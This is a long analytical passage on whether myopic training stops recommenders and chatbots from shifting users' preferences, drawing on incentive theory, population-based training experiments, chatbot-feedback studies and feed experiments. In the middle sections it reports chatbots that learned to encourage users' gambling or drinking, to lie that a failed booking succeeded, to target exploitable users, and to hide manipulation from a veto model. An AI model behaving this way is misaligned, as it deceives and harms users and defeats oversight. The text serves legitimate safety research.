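An auditor would have to change something to tell the two reasons apart. The auditor could test readers who start between 0.275 and 0.50, since the ten-visit app shows them sensational news and the per-episode app doesn't. The auditor could also penalize the app for each sensational story and gradually raise the penalty. The per-episode app switches the reader at 0.55 to dry news once the penalty exceeds 0.05, but the ten-visit app doesn't switch until the penalty exceeds 0.275.

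These tests rely on knowing how stories affect clicks and tastes. Carey and colleagues cite an argument that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

Reading all of a system's software may not settle whether the system has an incentive to change something or changes it only as a side effect, because the answer can depend on which part the analyst treats as the agent. Carey considers a Q-learning system, which picks the action with the highest estimated future reward. If the analyst treats the whole system as one agent pursuing reward, it can have an instrumental control incentive on the future state of the world. If the analyst treats only the part that compares the estimates as the agent, that part's effect on the future state is a side effect, even though the physical system is the same.

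A ten-visit news app built this way would store two estimates for the first visit of the reader at 0.45: 6.75 clicks if it starts with a sensational story and 6.35 if it starts with a dry one. The part of the app that picks the larger number would choose the same story whether or not her taste later changed as predicted. But the first number is larger only because someone or something predicted that her taste would rise. Carey warns that a harmful influence can be finely tuned to the system's objective even when the chosen diagram shows no instrumental control incentive. He says more research is needed on how to decide which parts of a system to treat as making the decisions.

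### What depends on the label

The label matters partly because it helps predict what a system will do when circumstances change. Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that incentives help predict behavior without a full understanding of a system's internal workings. Suppose the newsroom finds a style of sensational story that raises $s$ by 0.10 at each showing instead of 0.05. The ten-visit app then shows sensational news to every reader who starts above 0.05, instead of only those who start above 0.275. The per-episode app still makes the same first choice for every reader, showing sensational news only to those above 0.50, though it now changes them twice as fast. If a system has an instrumental control incentive, we can expect it to take advantage of new ways to influence people. Knowing only that it has an impact incentive doesn't justify that expectation,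 because the label doesn't specify why the system has its effect.

For questions of blame, Carey uses a definition of intent developed by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. A system intends to influence a variable by choosing its best policy $\pi^*$ over a worse one $\pi'$ if the worse policy would have done at least as well with the effect on that variable guaranteed:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}\left[\mathcal{U}_{Z_{\pi^*}}\right] \geq \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\left[\mathcal{U}\right].$$

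$Z_{\pi^*}$ is the value the variable takes under the best policy. If no single variable is enough, $Z$ is the smallest set of variables that is.

The ten-visit app gets 6.75 clicks from the reader at 0.45 by showing her ten sensational stories, and 6.35 by showing her a dry story first and then nine sensational ones. If her taste were going to be 0.50 on the second visit anyway, starting with the dry story would bring 6.80 clicks. So the app shows the first sensational story in order to change her taste. The per-episode app doesn't intend to change the taste of the reader at 0.55, because even if her taste tomorrow were guaranteed, a dry story would still bring only 0.50 clicks today.

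Carey applies this test to the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. The test also concerns only the software. If a company sees from its records that readers who start at 0.55 end up at 1 and leaves the app running, it has made its own decision, and the app's lack of intent is a poor excuse.

The remedy also depends on whether the preference change is labeled as incentivized or as a side effect. Carey recommends a path-specific objective if the worry is deliberate manipulation. This objective still lets preferences drift for other reasons, such as when someone discovers a new interest. It doesn't help the reader at 0.55, because their per-episode app has no incentive to manipulate them.

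If the concern is preference change itself, Carey recommends an *impact measure*, which penalizes movement away from a baseline. In his example, politically motivated creators are drawing a platform's users into extremism, and the operator wants the recommender to counteract this by suppressing their content. The penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions. Carey accepts that incentive where the operator has a clear idea of how those opinions should develop. Without a clear idea, the operator would be creating an incentive for the recommender to steer users' politics toward a baseline chosen without good grounds.

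## Whether training really ignores what happens after the episode

The verdicts on the per-episode app are based on the assumption that its training counts only clicks from one visit. But an operator also decides where an episode ends, which of several trained versions to release, and what data to train the next version on. Any of these decisions can bring back rewards that the per-episode objective was meant to exclude.

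### Payoffs inside the episode

Suppose the reader now goes through four stories on each visit, and the app maximizes total clicks per visit. Four stories are just enough for sensational news to get more clicks from a reader who starts at $s = 0.45$, so the app shows it, and she leaves at 0.65. If the change lasts, she starts the next visit at 0.65 and reaches $s = 1$ by the end of the third visit. Training favored raising $s$ only because doing so led to more clicks later in the same visit, so the lasting change was a side effect that training did not reward.

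Tastes in news may take weeks to change, but a conversation lasting a few minutes can affect someone's mood, their view on a single question or their trust in an adviser.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, in conversations where the chatbot replied only once or twice. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already behaved safely in nearly all of their tests. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot with the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then collected new conversations.

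They built four settings. In the first, users described a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage these behaviors. In the second, it learned to agree with users' politics, however extreme. In the third, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

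The fourth setting is structured like the four-story visit. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as online gambling. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users tried the harmful activity much more often. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't reliably feel good right away. They argue that a chatbot could still learn to identify the people who do feel good right away after making them.

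They tested that kind of targeting in the first setting by making only some users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful replies. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background notes and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In a variant where half the users were gameable, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse than the original model.

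The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, and the same training produced it in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Safety examples did little to prevent it, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using a second model to veto harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop lying and instead steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

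None of these experiments measured a lasting change in anyone's preferences, and the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they think would suggest deeper and more durable effects on the user. The experiments do show that a short horizon helps little when the user gives the reward immediately. Two of the four settings lasted a single reply, so there was no later reward to cut off, and MONA isn't claimed to prevent hacks that fit into one step. Users can also be shortsighted and rate a reply before its consequences arrive. Someone who got encouragement to gamble may go on gambling after the conversation ends, without reducing the chatbot's reward.

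The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what better long-horizon methods would do.

A milder version of the problem appeared in a commercial chatbot the next year. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT using, among other changes, an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings had probably amplified the problem. Because OpenAI made the changes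 together, the incident can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

### Selection in an outer loop

A company can train every version of its app on single visits and still reward effects that build up over ten, if it chooses between versions with a ten-visit test. Suppose the news company has two versions. One predicts clicks correctly. The other overestimates the appeal of sensational stories by 0.06, so it predicts 0.51 for the reader whose actual chance of clicking on one is 0.45, and shows her sensational news. The accurate version wins a one-visit test by 0.50 expected clicks to 0.45, but gets only 5.00 to the mistaken version's 6.75 in a ten-visit test.

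Neither version gained anything during training from the rise in $s$, and the second just has a bug. But a company that releases whichever version does better over ten visits will release the one with the bug, because the bug changes readers. Machine-learning researchers call the training of each version the *inner loop* and the slower process that chooses among versions the *outer loop*.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner that would come to act on it, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from one that wouldn't. For the reader at 0.45, the incentive to raise $s$ is present over ten visits but hidden from per-visit training, and the ten-visit test reveals it.

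They studied an automated outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a set number of steps, the *interval*, it scores every learner and replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how fast each learner adjusts. Many tuning methods change only such settings, but population-based training also copies what the learners have learned. If a learner happens to change its environment in a way that raises its score, its learned behavior spreads along with its settings.

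### Two tests for a hidden incentive

When a recommender fails to exploit an incentive, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the problem may be too hard. To separate these explanations, Krueger and colleagues built two environments so simple that any learner should act on the incentive if it is revealed. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

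In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero. Its best prediction at any one step is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and so easy to predict. This raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 at the current step and lowers it by $\sigma^2$ at the next, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance the first number would otherwise have had. A learner passes by predicting zero and fails to the extent that it makes a worse prediction now to make the next step easier.

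The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It can cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on what it did last time:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the reward at the current step by 0.5 and raises the reward at the next step by 1. In the earlier notation, $D_0$ is −0.5 and $D_F$ is 1, the same signs as for a sensational story shown to the reader at 0.45. A learner that gives no weight to the future should always defect and earn −0.5 per step, although always cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation counts as failure here, despite its name, because it means the learner has begun to give up immediate reward to change its later situation.

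Ordinary learners that gave no weight to the future almost always passed both tests. When Krueger and colleagues used population-based training on the same learners, with the same reward or loss, the learners often failed. Larger populations raised the failure rate because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner that selection could spread. Shorter intervals between selection steps also raised it because they allowed more rounds of selection.

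The failures can't be fully explained by the outer loop looking further ahead than the inner one, since learners also failed with an interval of a single step, when the outer loop scores only the current reward. The paper's appendix gives an example that starts with five learners, all cooperating and earning 0. One switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 because it cooperated at the previous step, and selection copies it over a second learner. At the next step the copy also earns 0.5, but the original defector now earns −0.5.

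Continuing the example by hand shows that the defectors soon disappear. Once both have defected twice, they each earn −0.5, below the cooperators' 0, and selection starts replacing them. A replacement earns −1 on its first move because it inherits a situation that defection has made worse, but the learner that overwrites it is another cooperator. Within a few more steps, all five are cooperating again. No step of this process takes future rewards into account. Selection favors learners that have been cooperating because they tend to be in good situations, which raise their current rewards.

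### A learner that credits its habits

A learner can make the same mistake with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues had a Q-learning system play the prisoner's dilemma with zero weight on future rewards. It kept a running average of the reward that followed each move, made the move with the higher average 90 percent of the time, and chose at random otherwise. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

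If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, whatever it did now, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so it would defect. But it doesn't observe its previous move, and its moves come in long runs. While it is mostly cooperating, cooperation earns about −0.05 on average and an occasional random defection about 0.45. The average for defection rises above the average for cooperation, and the learner switches to defecting. Now nearly every step is a defection following a defection, which earns about −0.45, so the average for defection soon falls below the average for cooperation. The learner returns to cooperating, and the cycle repeats. In the cooperating runs, both averages hovered around −0.07.

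This result is more fragile than those with population-based training. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, only 10 mostly cooperated. The learner always came to defect unless it started with one invented memory of a bad defection and a first step that treated the previous move as cooperation. But where cooperation took hold, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

So a discount factor of zero in the code doesn't guarantee myopic behavior. To behave myopically, the learner also has to separate an action's own effect from the effect of the situation in which it usually takes that action. The news app could do this because it had each reader's current $s$, but a system given only average click rates might not be able to.

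### Drift in a simulated news feed

The unit tests show that an outer loop can reveal an incentive. To see what that might do to users, Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to their toy news feed, where recommendations change both what users like and who comes back. The recommender, a small neural network, tries to predict clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it learns to predict better or because it ends up with users who are easier to predict.

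They ran 20 trials with a population of 20 recommenders each, once with an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps and once without it. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, users' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. One type of user typically dominated after a few hundred steps.

Higher accuracy by itself speeds up drift in this simulation, so Krueger and colleagues also compared feeds at equal accuracy. Feeds under selection caused more drift than ordinary ones above 60 percent accuracy, and less below it. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive. If so, a test on a weak recommender would be falsely reassuring.

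The comparison is evidence about the outer loop, not about people, because the drift is built in. The pattern also depends on the settings. It held as long as users started out roughly evenly divided among types and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. Nobody knows whether real audiences meet these conditions.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment in a fixed order. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates then loses 0.5, and the next learner to arrive gets the extra 1. Because selection compares learners, helping a rival lowers the cooperator's own chance of being selected.

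Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in small populations with short intervals between selections. Ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping also stopped the Q-learning system from ever settling into mostly cooperating.

Rotating recommenders among copies of the simulated news feed had no significant effect on drift under population-based training, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. All 20 copies began with the same users, but each set of users changed in response to the recommendations it received. A recommender moved to another copy therefore met users with different interests, and what it had learned might not suit them. Krueger and colleagues consider the technique unsuitable for the news feed for this reason. It may also matter that only the last move carries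 over in the prisoner's dilemma, while every recommendation has a lasting effect on a simulated user.

A real company could try something similar by randomly reassigning people among versions of its feed every day, so that no version benefits from having changed its users. Divergence might be a smaller problem with a large shared pool of users, though that is a guess. A clearer drawback is that the company would lose one of the better ways of catching a version that wears out readers' trust with misleading headlines, because the damage would spread to the other versions in the test.

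### Choosing versions by whether people come back

Companies often choose between versions of a product with an A/B test, in which different groups of users get different versions for a while. OpenAI says that before it releases a ChatGPT update, it compares versions on users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company.

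For that month's update, engineers narrowed many candidate versions to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway and soon had to withdraw the update. In its own account, OpenAI confirmed that positive signals from test users outweighed the testers' doubts, but it did not mention return rates as a reason.

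If the employees are right, a model trained to earn high ratings for its responses was then put through an outer loop, a test that also measured what people did the next day. A company spokesperson gave a benign explanation, that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. The reporting doesn't establish that HH brought people back by changing them. They may have liked it from the first reply and kept liking it, as the reader at 0.55 likes sensational news from the first visit. If HH's lead in return rates had grown the longer people used it, that would have been a reason to suspect a change in the users, but not proof, since people who dislike a product also stop using it.

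This outer loop is also much weaker than population-based training. OpenAI says it released five major updates to the model in about a year. Each was chosen from a few candidates, and people could reject the one with the best numbers, though they didn't this time. The unit tests revealed the least when populations were small and intervals were long.

### Outer loops run by AI agents

Automation could speed such loops up. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe software agents at YouTube, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose changes to the recommender, train the results and decide which ones to test on live users. They write the task as

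$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi} \mathcal{M}\big(\theta^*(\Phi)\big)$$

subject to limits such as training cost. $\Phi$ is the configuration, which includes the structure of the model and the definition of its reward. $\theta^*(\Phi)$ is the model that results from training under that configuration. $\mathcal{M}$ stands for the business metrics that the company ultimately cares about, which take days or weeks to observe. The inner loop trains on a reward built from interactions within a session, and the outer loop chooses among configurations by $\mathcal{M}$.

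This process selects configurations rather than copying learned parameters directly from one live model to another, as population-based training does, but it can rewrite the reward. If some behavior within a session predicts that people will watch more next week, an agent can add that behavior to the reward, and the inner loop will optimize for it without considering anything after the session. Wang and colleagues say that their agents devised reward functions aimed at long-term engagement and that the system has led to several launches at YouTube. They label the metrics "Metric#1" and "Metric#2" in the prompts they publish, so outsiders can't tell from the prompts how much weight return visits get.

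*AgentX* (2026) reports a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. In three weeks its agents turned 374 ideas into 10 changes judged fit for release in live A/B tests, and the company credits them with a 0.561 percent increase in the time people spend in the app. *RecHarness* (2026) lists further systems of this kind. In the search-ranking system that *MLE Agents* (2026) describes, people still set the objectives, review the final models and control the live experiments, so the outer loop is not left entirely to software.

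These papers document selection on delayed results. The selected changes may work partly by altering users' tastes, but that is conjecture, and none of the metrics just described would distinguish this from a better service. The unit tests suggest that more candidates and faster rounds make such an effect more likely. An outer loop can also do good, for the same reasons that favor long horizons. For example, a ten-visit test would lead the company to drop a version of the news app that shows the misleading headline.

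### Retraining and memory

Operators often retrain a system on the behavior of people who have already used it. Williams and colleagues describe repeated deployment and retraining as standard for recommenders and documented for some chatbots. Retraining needn't involve an outer loop, because nobody has to choose between versions based on their later results, but it can still spread a side effect from one user to another.

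If the per-episode app has served the readers at 0.55 and 0.45 ten times each, the first has seen ten sensational stories, and her click probability has risen from 0.55 to 1, averaging 0.775. The second has seen only dry news. The company now trains a simpler version that treats the two as the same kind of reader. All its data on sensational news comes from the first reader, whom that news has changed, so it predicts 0.775 for both and shows the second reader sensational stories too. After two of them, as with exploration, even a version that knew her exact tastes would keep showing them. As with the Q-learning system, the average credits an action for a situation that the action helped to create. How often this happens on real platforms is unknown, and good data on individual readers would prevent this particular mistake.

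Some chatbots keep notes on a user from one conversation to the next. These notes carry the results of earlier influence into conversations that training treats as separate, though they create no reward for changing anyone. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, warns that access to a user's profile or history can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with her at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI says that memory has made flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

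Memory may also make it easier to earn reward within one episode. In the main experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot used notes about each user to identify whom it could safely encourage. When the researchers removed the notes and made the two kinds of user hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to distinguish them in one-turn conversations but had no trouble in two-turn conversations. With notes from earlier chats, it could begin encouraging those users in its first reply.

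## How far people drift under influence that was not aimed at them

An operator could close all of these routes back to long-term reward and still change its users, just as the per-episode app changes the reader at 0.55. How much that matters depends on how stable people are. Farquhar and colleagues' proposal requires people to be stable enough that influence not aimed at them rarely does harm. Their experiment with a simulated news feed shows what can happen when people are less stable than that.

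### Drift without an incentive

In a rerun of Krueger and colleagues' feed, removing the incentive to change users' interests slowed the drift in those interests but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A random feed spreads its small effects over ten topics, so they partly offset each other, while an accurate feed keeps affecting users' interest in the same few topics.

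The rerun also included context swapping, which rotates recommenders among copies of the environment. At first, the rotation slowed learning, and users' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger. An operator who had stopped the test early would have wrongly concluded that context swapping was a good safeguard.

Farquhar and colleagues programmed how susceptible the simulated people were, so we can't learn from the experiment whether real people behave the same way. They also couldn't score the drift as good or bad, because they didn't know what desirable behavior for preferences would be.

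They add that anything deliberate action can damage is also unstable under some accidental behavior, because a system with no aim could take the same actions by chance. They consider stability more plausible for things that already withstand competitive pressure, such as political preferences.

### Mere exposure and preference amplification

The rule that people come to like what they see has some support in psychology. Curmei and colleagues describe a 1968 experiment at Oregon State University in which someone attended a course while completely covered by a black bag. The other students were hostile at first and later became friendly. A review of the first three decades of research on mere exposure covered some 200 studies, but many experiments in this field use meaningless material, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't know Japanese. This rules out earlier familiarity but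 makes the experiments very unlike a news feed.

In a simulation of mere exposure, a user's taste wanders around the middle of the range when items are shown at random, and converges on a single item when that item is shown repeatedly. Neither outcome requires a recommender that plans ahead.

A second mechanism adds a recommender that learns. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, study a loop in which the system recommends an item, the user reacts, and the system adjusts its estimate of her taste to fit the reaction. They assume that her true probability of liking an item $x$ is

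$$\pi(x) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s)$$

where $s$ is the system's score for the item and $\sigma(s)$ is the probability it predicts from that score. The second term is the user's drift. Her sensitivity $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ keeps the total within the range of a probability. The function $r(s)$ is positive for items with positive scores and negative for items with negative scores. It is strongest for fairly mild opinions and fades for firm ones.

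With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a score of 0.5, the system predicts that she will like the item with probability 0.62, but the true probability is 0.79, so the next update raises the score. Her true probability still exceeds the new prediction, so the score rises again. For an item with a score of −0.5, the predicted probability is 0.38 and the true probability is 0.21, so that score keeps falling.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this loop has only one resting point, where the system scores every item zero. From any other starting point, the estimated taste grows stronger at every step. The system chooses items by their current scores, learns from the latest reaction, and is not rewarded for later clicks, so a recommender optimized one episode at a time could produce all of these effects.

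Further simulations started from real ratings of films and songs. A user's probability of liking an item moved toward 1 if the item's score was positive and toward 0 otherwise, and recommendations concentrated on items that resembled the user's initial taste. Another simulation used artificial items. Users who initially leaned toward a rare type of content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1 percent of the total, because ordinary items that resembled the rare type led to it.

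The real ratings supplied only the starting points, however, and the equation produced the drift. Curmei and colleagues object that in such a model the system's estimate of a user's taste directly changes that taste, which may get the causal order wrong. In the formula, a change in $s$ changes what the user likes even if she has seen nothing new. They also cite audits of real platforms that found recommendations were more varied than what people consume on their own, and that did not find the strong extremism theoretical models predict.

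Kalimeris and colleagues ran one experiment on real people, at Facebook. They picked users for whom borderline nudity made up over 25 percent of the videos they were shown in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, the video recommender multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the ordinary ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent.

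The experiment measured what people saw and how much they interacted, but not what they liked. The gap between the groups might have widened because tastes changed, or because the recommender received fewer reactions to such videos and lowered its estimates. The rise in interactions is some evidence against strong amplification, because if heavy exposure had made these users want more and more borderline nudity, taking it away should have reduced their engagement, at least at first.

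### Experiments on political feeds

Randomized experiments on social media measure people's opinions directly. They provide evidence about how stable those opinions are but little about myopia, because their algorithmic feeds may not optimize purely one episode at a time and their chronological feeds don't optimize anything.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for some users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this substantially changed the political content those users saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect from like-minded content or amplified political news.

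These null results are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because the experiment removed an algorithm that had already had time to influence people. If the algorithm had changed their opinions years earlier and the change had lasted, removing it would also have shown no effect.

Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested switching feeds in both directions on X. In the summer of 2023 they paid active US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The table gives average answers to the final survey, in percent.

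| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative toward Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on changed all four answers, but there was no significant change in any of them when it was switched off. People who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) than those who stayed on the chronological one, on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switch significantly affected party identification, hostility between the parties, or wellbeing.

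The algorithmic feed had slightly more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1 percent versus 14.6 percent) but far fewer posts from news organizations (11.3 percent versus 26.7 percent). It also had more posts from political activists (27.3 percent versus 21.5 percent).

People also began to follow some of the conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them. Followed accounts still appear in a chronological feed, so part of the algorithm's influence continues after it is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had not. They see this as a likely reason why switching the algorithm off had no effect, on X and perhaps also in the Meta experiment.

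Experiments in which people quit a platform altogether support this explanation, since quitting also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Quitting it during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the effect fell short of the preregistered threshold.

The results on X are mixed for Farquhar and colleagues' conjecture about political beliefs. Party identification did not change over seven weeks, but opinions on a criminal investigation and a foreign war did. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary of the study, suggests that deeper political identities may need more time to change. Someone has to judge whether a colder view of Zelensky is a bad outcome before deciding whether the shift in opinions counts as instability as defined by Farquhar and colleagues.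 They proposed removing incentives so that designers wouldn't have to make such judgments.

People who chose the chronological feed may differ from those who didn't in ways the researchers didn't observe, such as a wish for control, and might have reacted differently to the same content. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

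It is also unclear whether the influence was deliberate. Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began. They also cite a study that found the feed already favored right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. This makes a pure side effect more plausible but does not prove it.

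### Flattering chatbots

A chatbot can affect people's opinions on matters much closer to their own lives than a foreign war. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to ChatGPT describes how the model became more flattering, which a reward for individual replies may have encouraged. The account doesn't compare the opinions or habits of people who used the flattering version with those of people who didn't, so it doesn't show how much users changed.

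In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that affirmed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half to one that did not. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" than the second on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or repair the relationship in other ways.

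In another of their experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at about 2.07 points for being in the right and 1.34 for willingness to repair. In the journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added 801 participants and told some of them that the reply came from a person. This did not significantly change the effect of flattery on either rating.

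Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. In the notation used for the news app, $D_0$ is positive and $D_F$ probably is too, so a short horizon gives little protection. Optimizing only the rating of the present reply favors flattery and does not account for the user's lower willingness to apologize.

The size of the shift depends on the comparison. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the group that wasn't flattered received a reply agreeing with most outside readers that the person was in the wrong. The gap between the groups therefore combines any effect of flattery with any effect of criticism. The direction of the shift still matters in practice, because Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 commercial and open models, the AI affirmed the user in 51 percent of conflicts where human readers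 had judged the user to be in the wrong.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, separated affirmation from criticism by adding a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They also followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 participants either talked every other day about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

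The gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller in the flattering group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). People in the flattering group were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70, or 0.20 standard deviations), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of this to people comparing the flattering chatbot with the people in their lives, because it made them feel almost as well understood.

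Flattery did not change many other outcomes. The flattering group felt as well understood by other people as the neutral group did, showed as much intellectual humility, and did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person. They were more certain of their own views than people who talked to the challenging chatbot, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that some of the difference between the flattering and challenging groups comes from the effect of the challenging chatbot. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did.

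### Adding up small effects

Estimating the effect of a year of daily conversations by multiplying the effect of one assumes that each effect lasts and that the hundredth conversation has the same effect as the first. Under those assumptions, if one conversation makes someone slightly surer of herself, daily conversations would make her much surer within a year.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first assumption. Let every session add an amount $a$ to some attitude, and let a fraction $\lambda$ of the accumulated change survive until the next session. After $n$ sessions, the total is

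$$x_n = \lambda x_{n-1} + a = a\,\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}$$

if $\lambda$ is below 1, and simply $na$ if nothing fades. This is the same kind of pull back to a baseline that Curmei and colleagues use to model hedonic adaptation. The table uses one session a day and an invented effect of 0.02 standard deviations per session.

| Time for half the effect to fade | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 7 weeks | After 1 year |
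|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 week | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10 weeks | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 1.98 |
| never | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 7.30 |

A single-session experiment would give the same result in all four rows. Even a week of daily sessions would be too short to distinguish an effect that halves every ten weeks from a permanent one. After a year, the totals range from negligible to 7.3 standard deviations. Few attitudes could move that far, so if the effect never faded, later sessions would have to add less, perhaps because the person had little further to go.

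Fading also slows or limits drift in the news app example. The reader who starts at 0.55 still sees sensational news every time, but if half of her total gain in $s$ disappears between visits, her $s$ never rises above 0.65. If only a tenth disappears, she reaches 1 after 22 showings, compared with nine without fading.

The difference is clearer for the reader at 0.45. Without fading, two exploratory showings of sensational news on consecutive visits were enough to start the climb to 1. If half of each gain fades, $s$ is back below 0.49 by the third visit, and the app returns to dry news. If a tenth fades, $s$ is still about 0.54, so the app shows sensational news again and the climb continues. The app and the size of each push are the same in both cases, so the rate of fading determines whether the effect of the accident disappears or takes over her reading.

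Measuring how quickly these changes fade would settle much of this, but the experiments on feeds and chatbots mostly provide hints. Curmei and colleagues review studies of hedonic adaptation, but these measure enjoyment, which may fade at a different rate from an opinion about, say, a war. In one study, people's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it.

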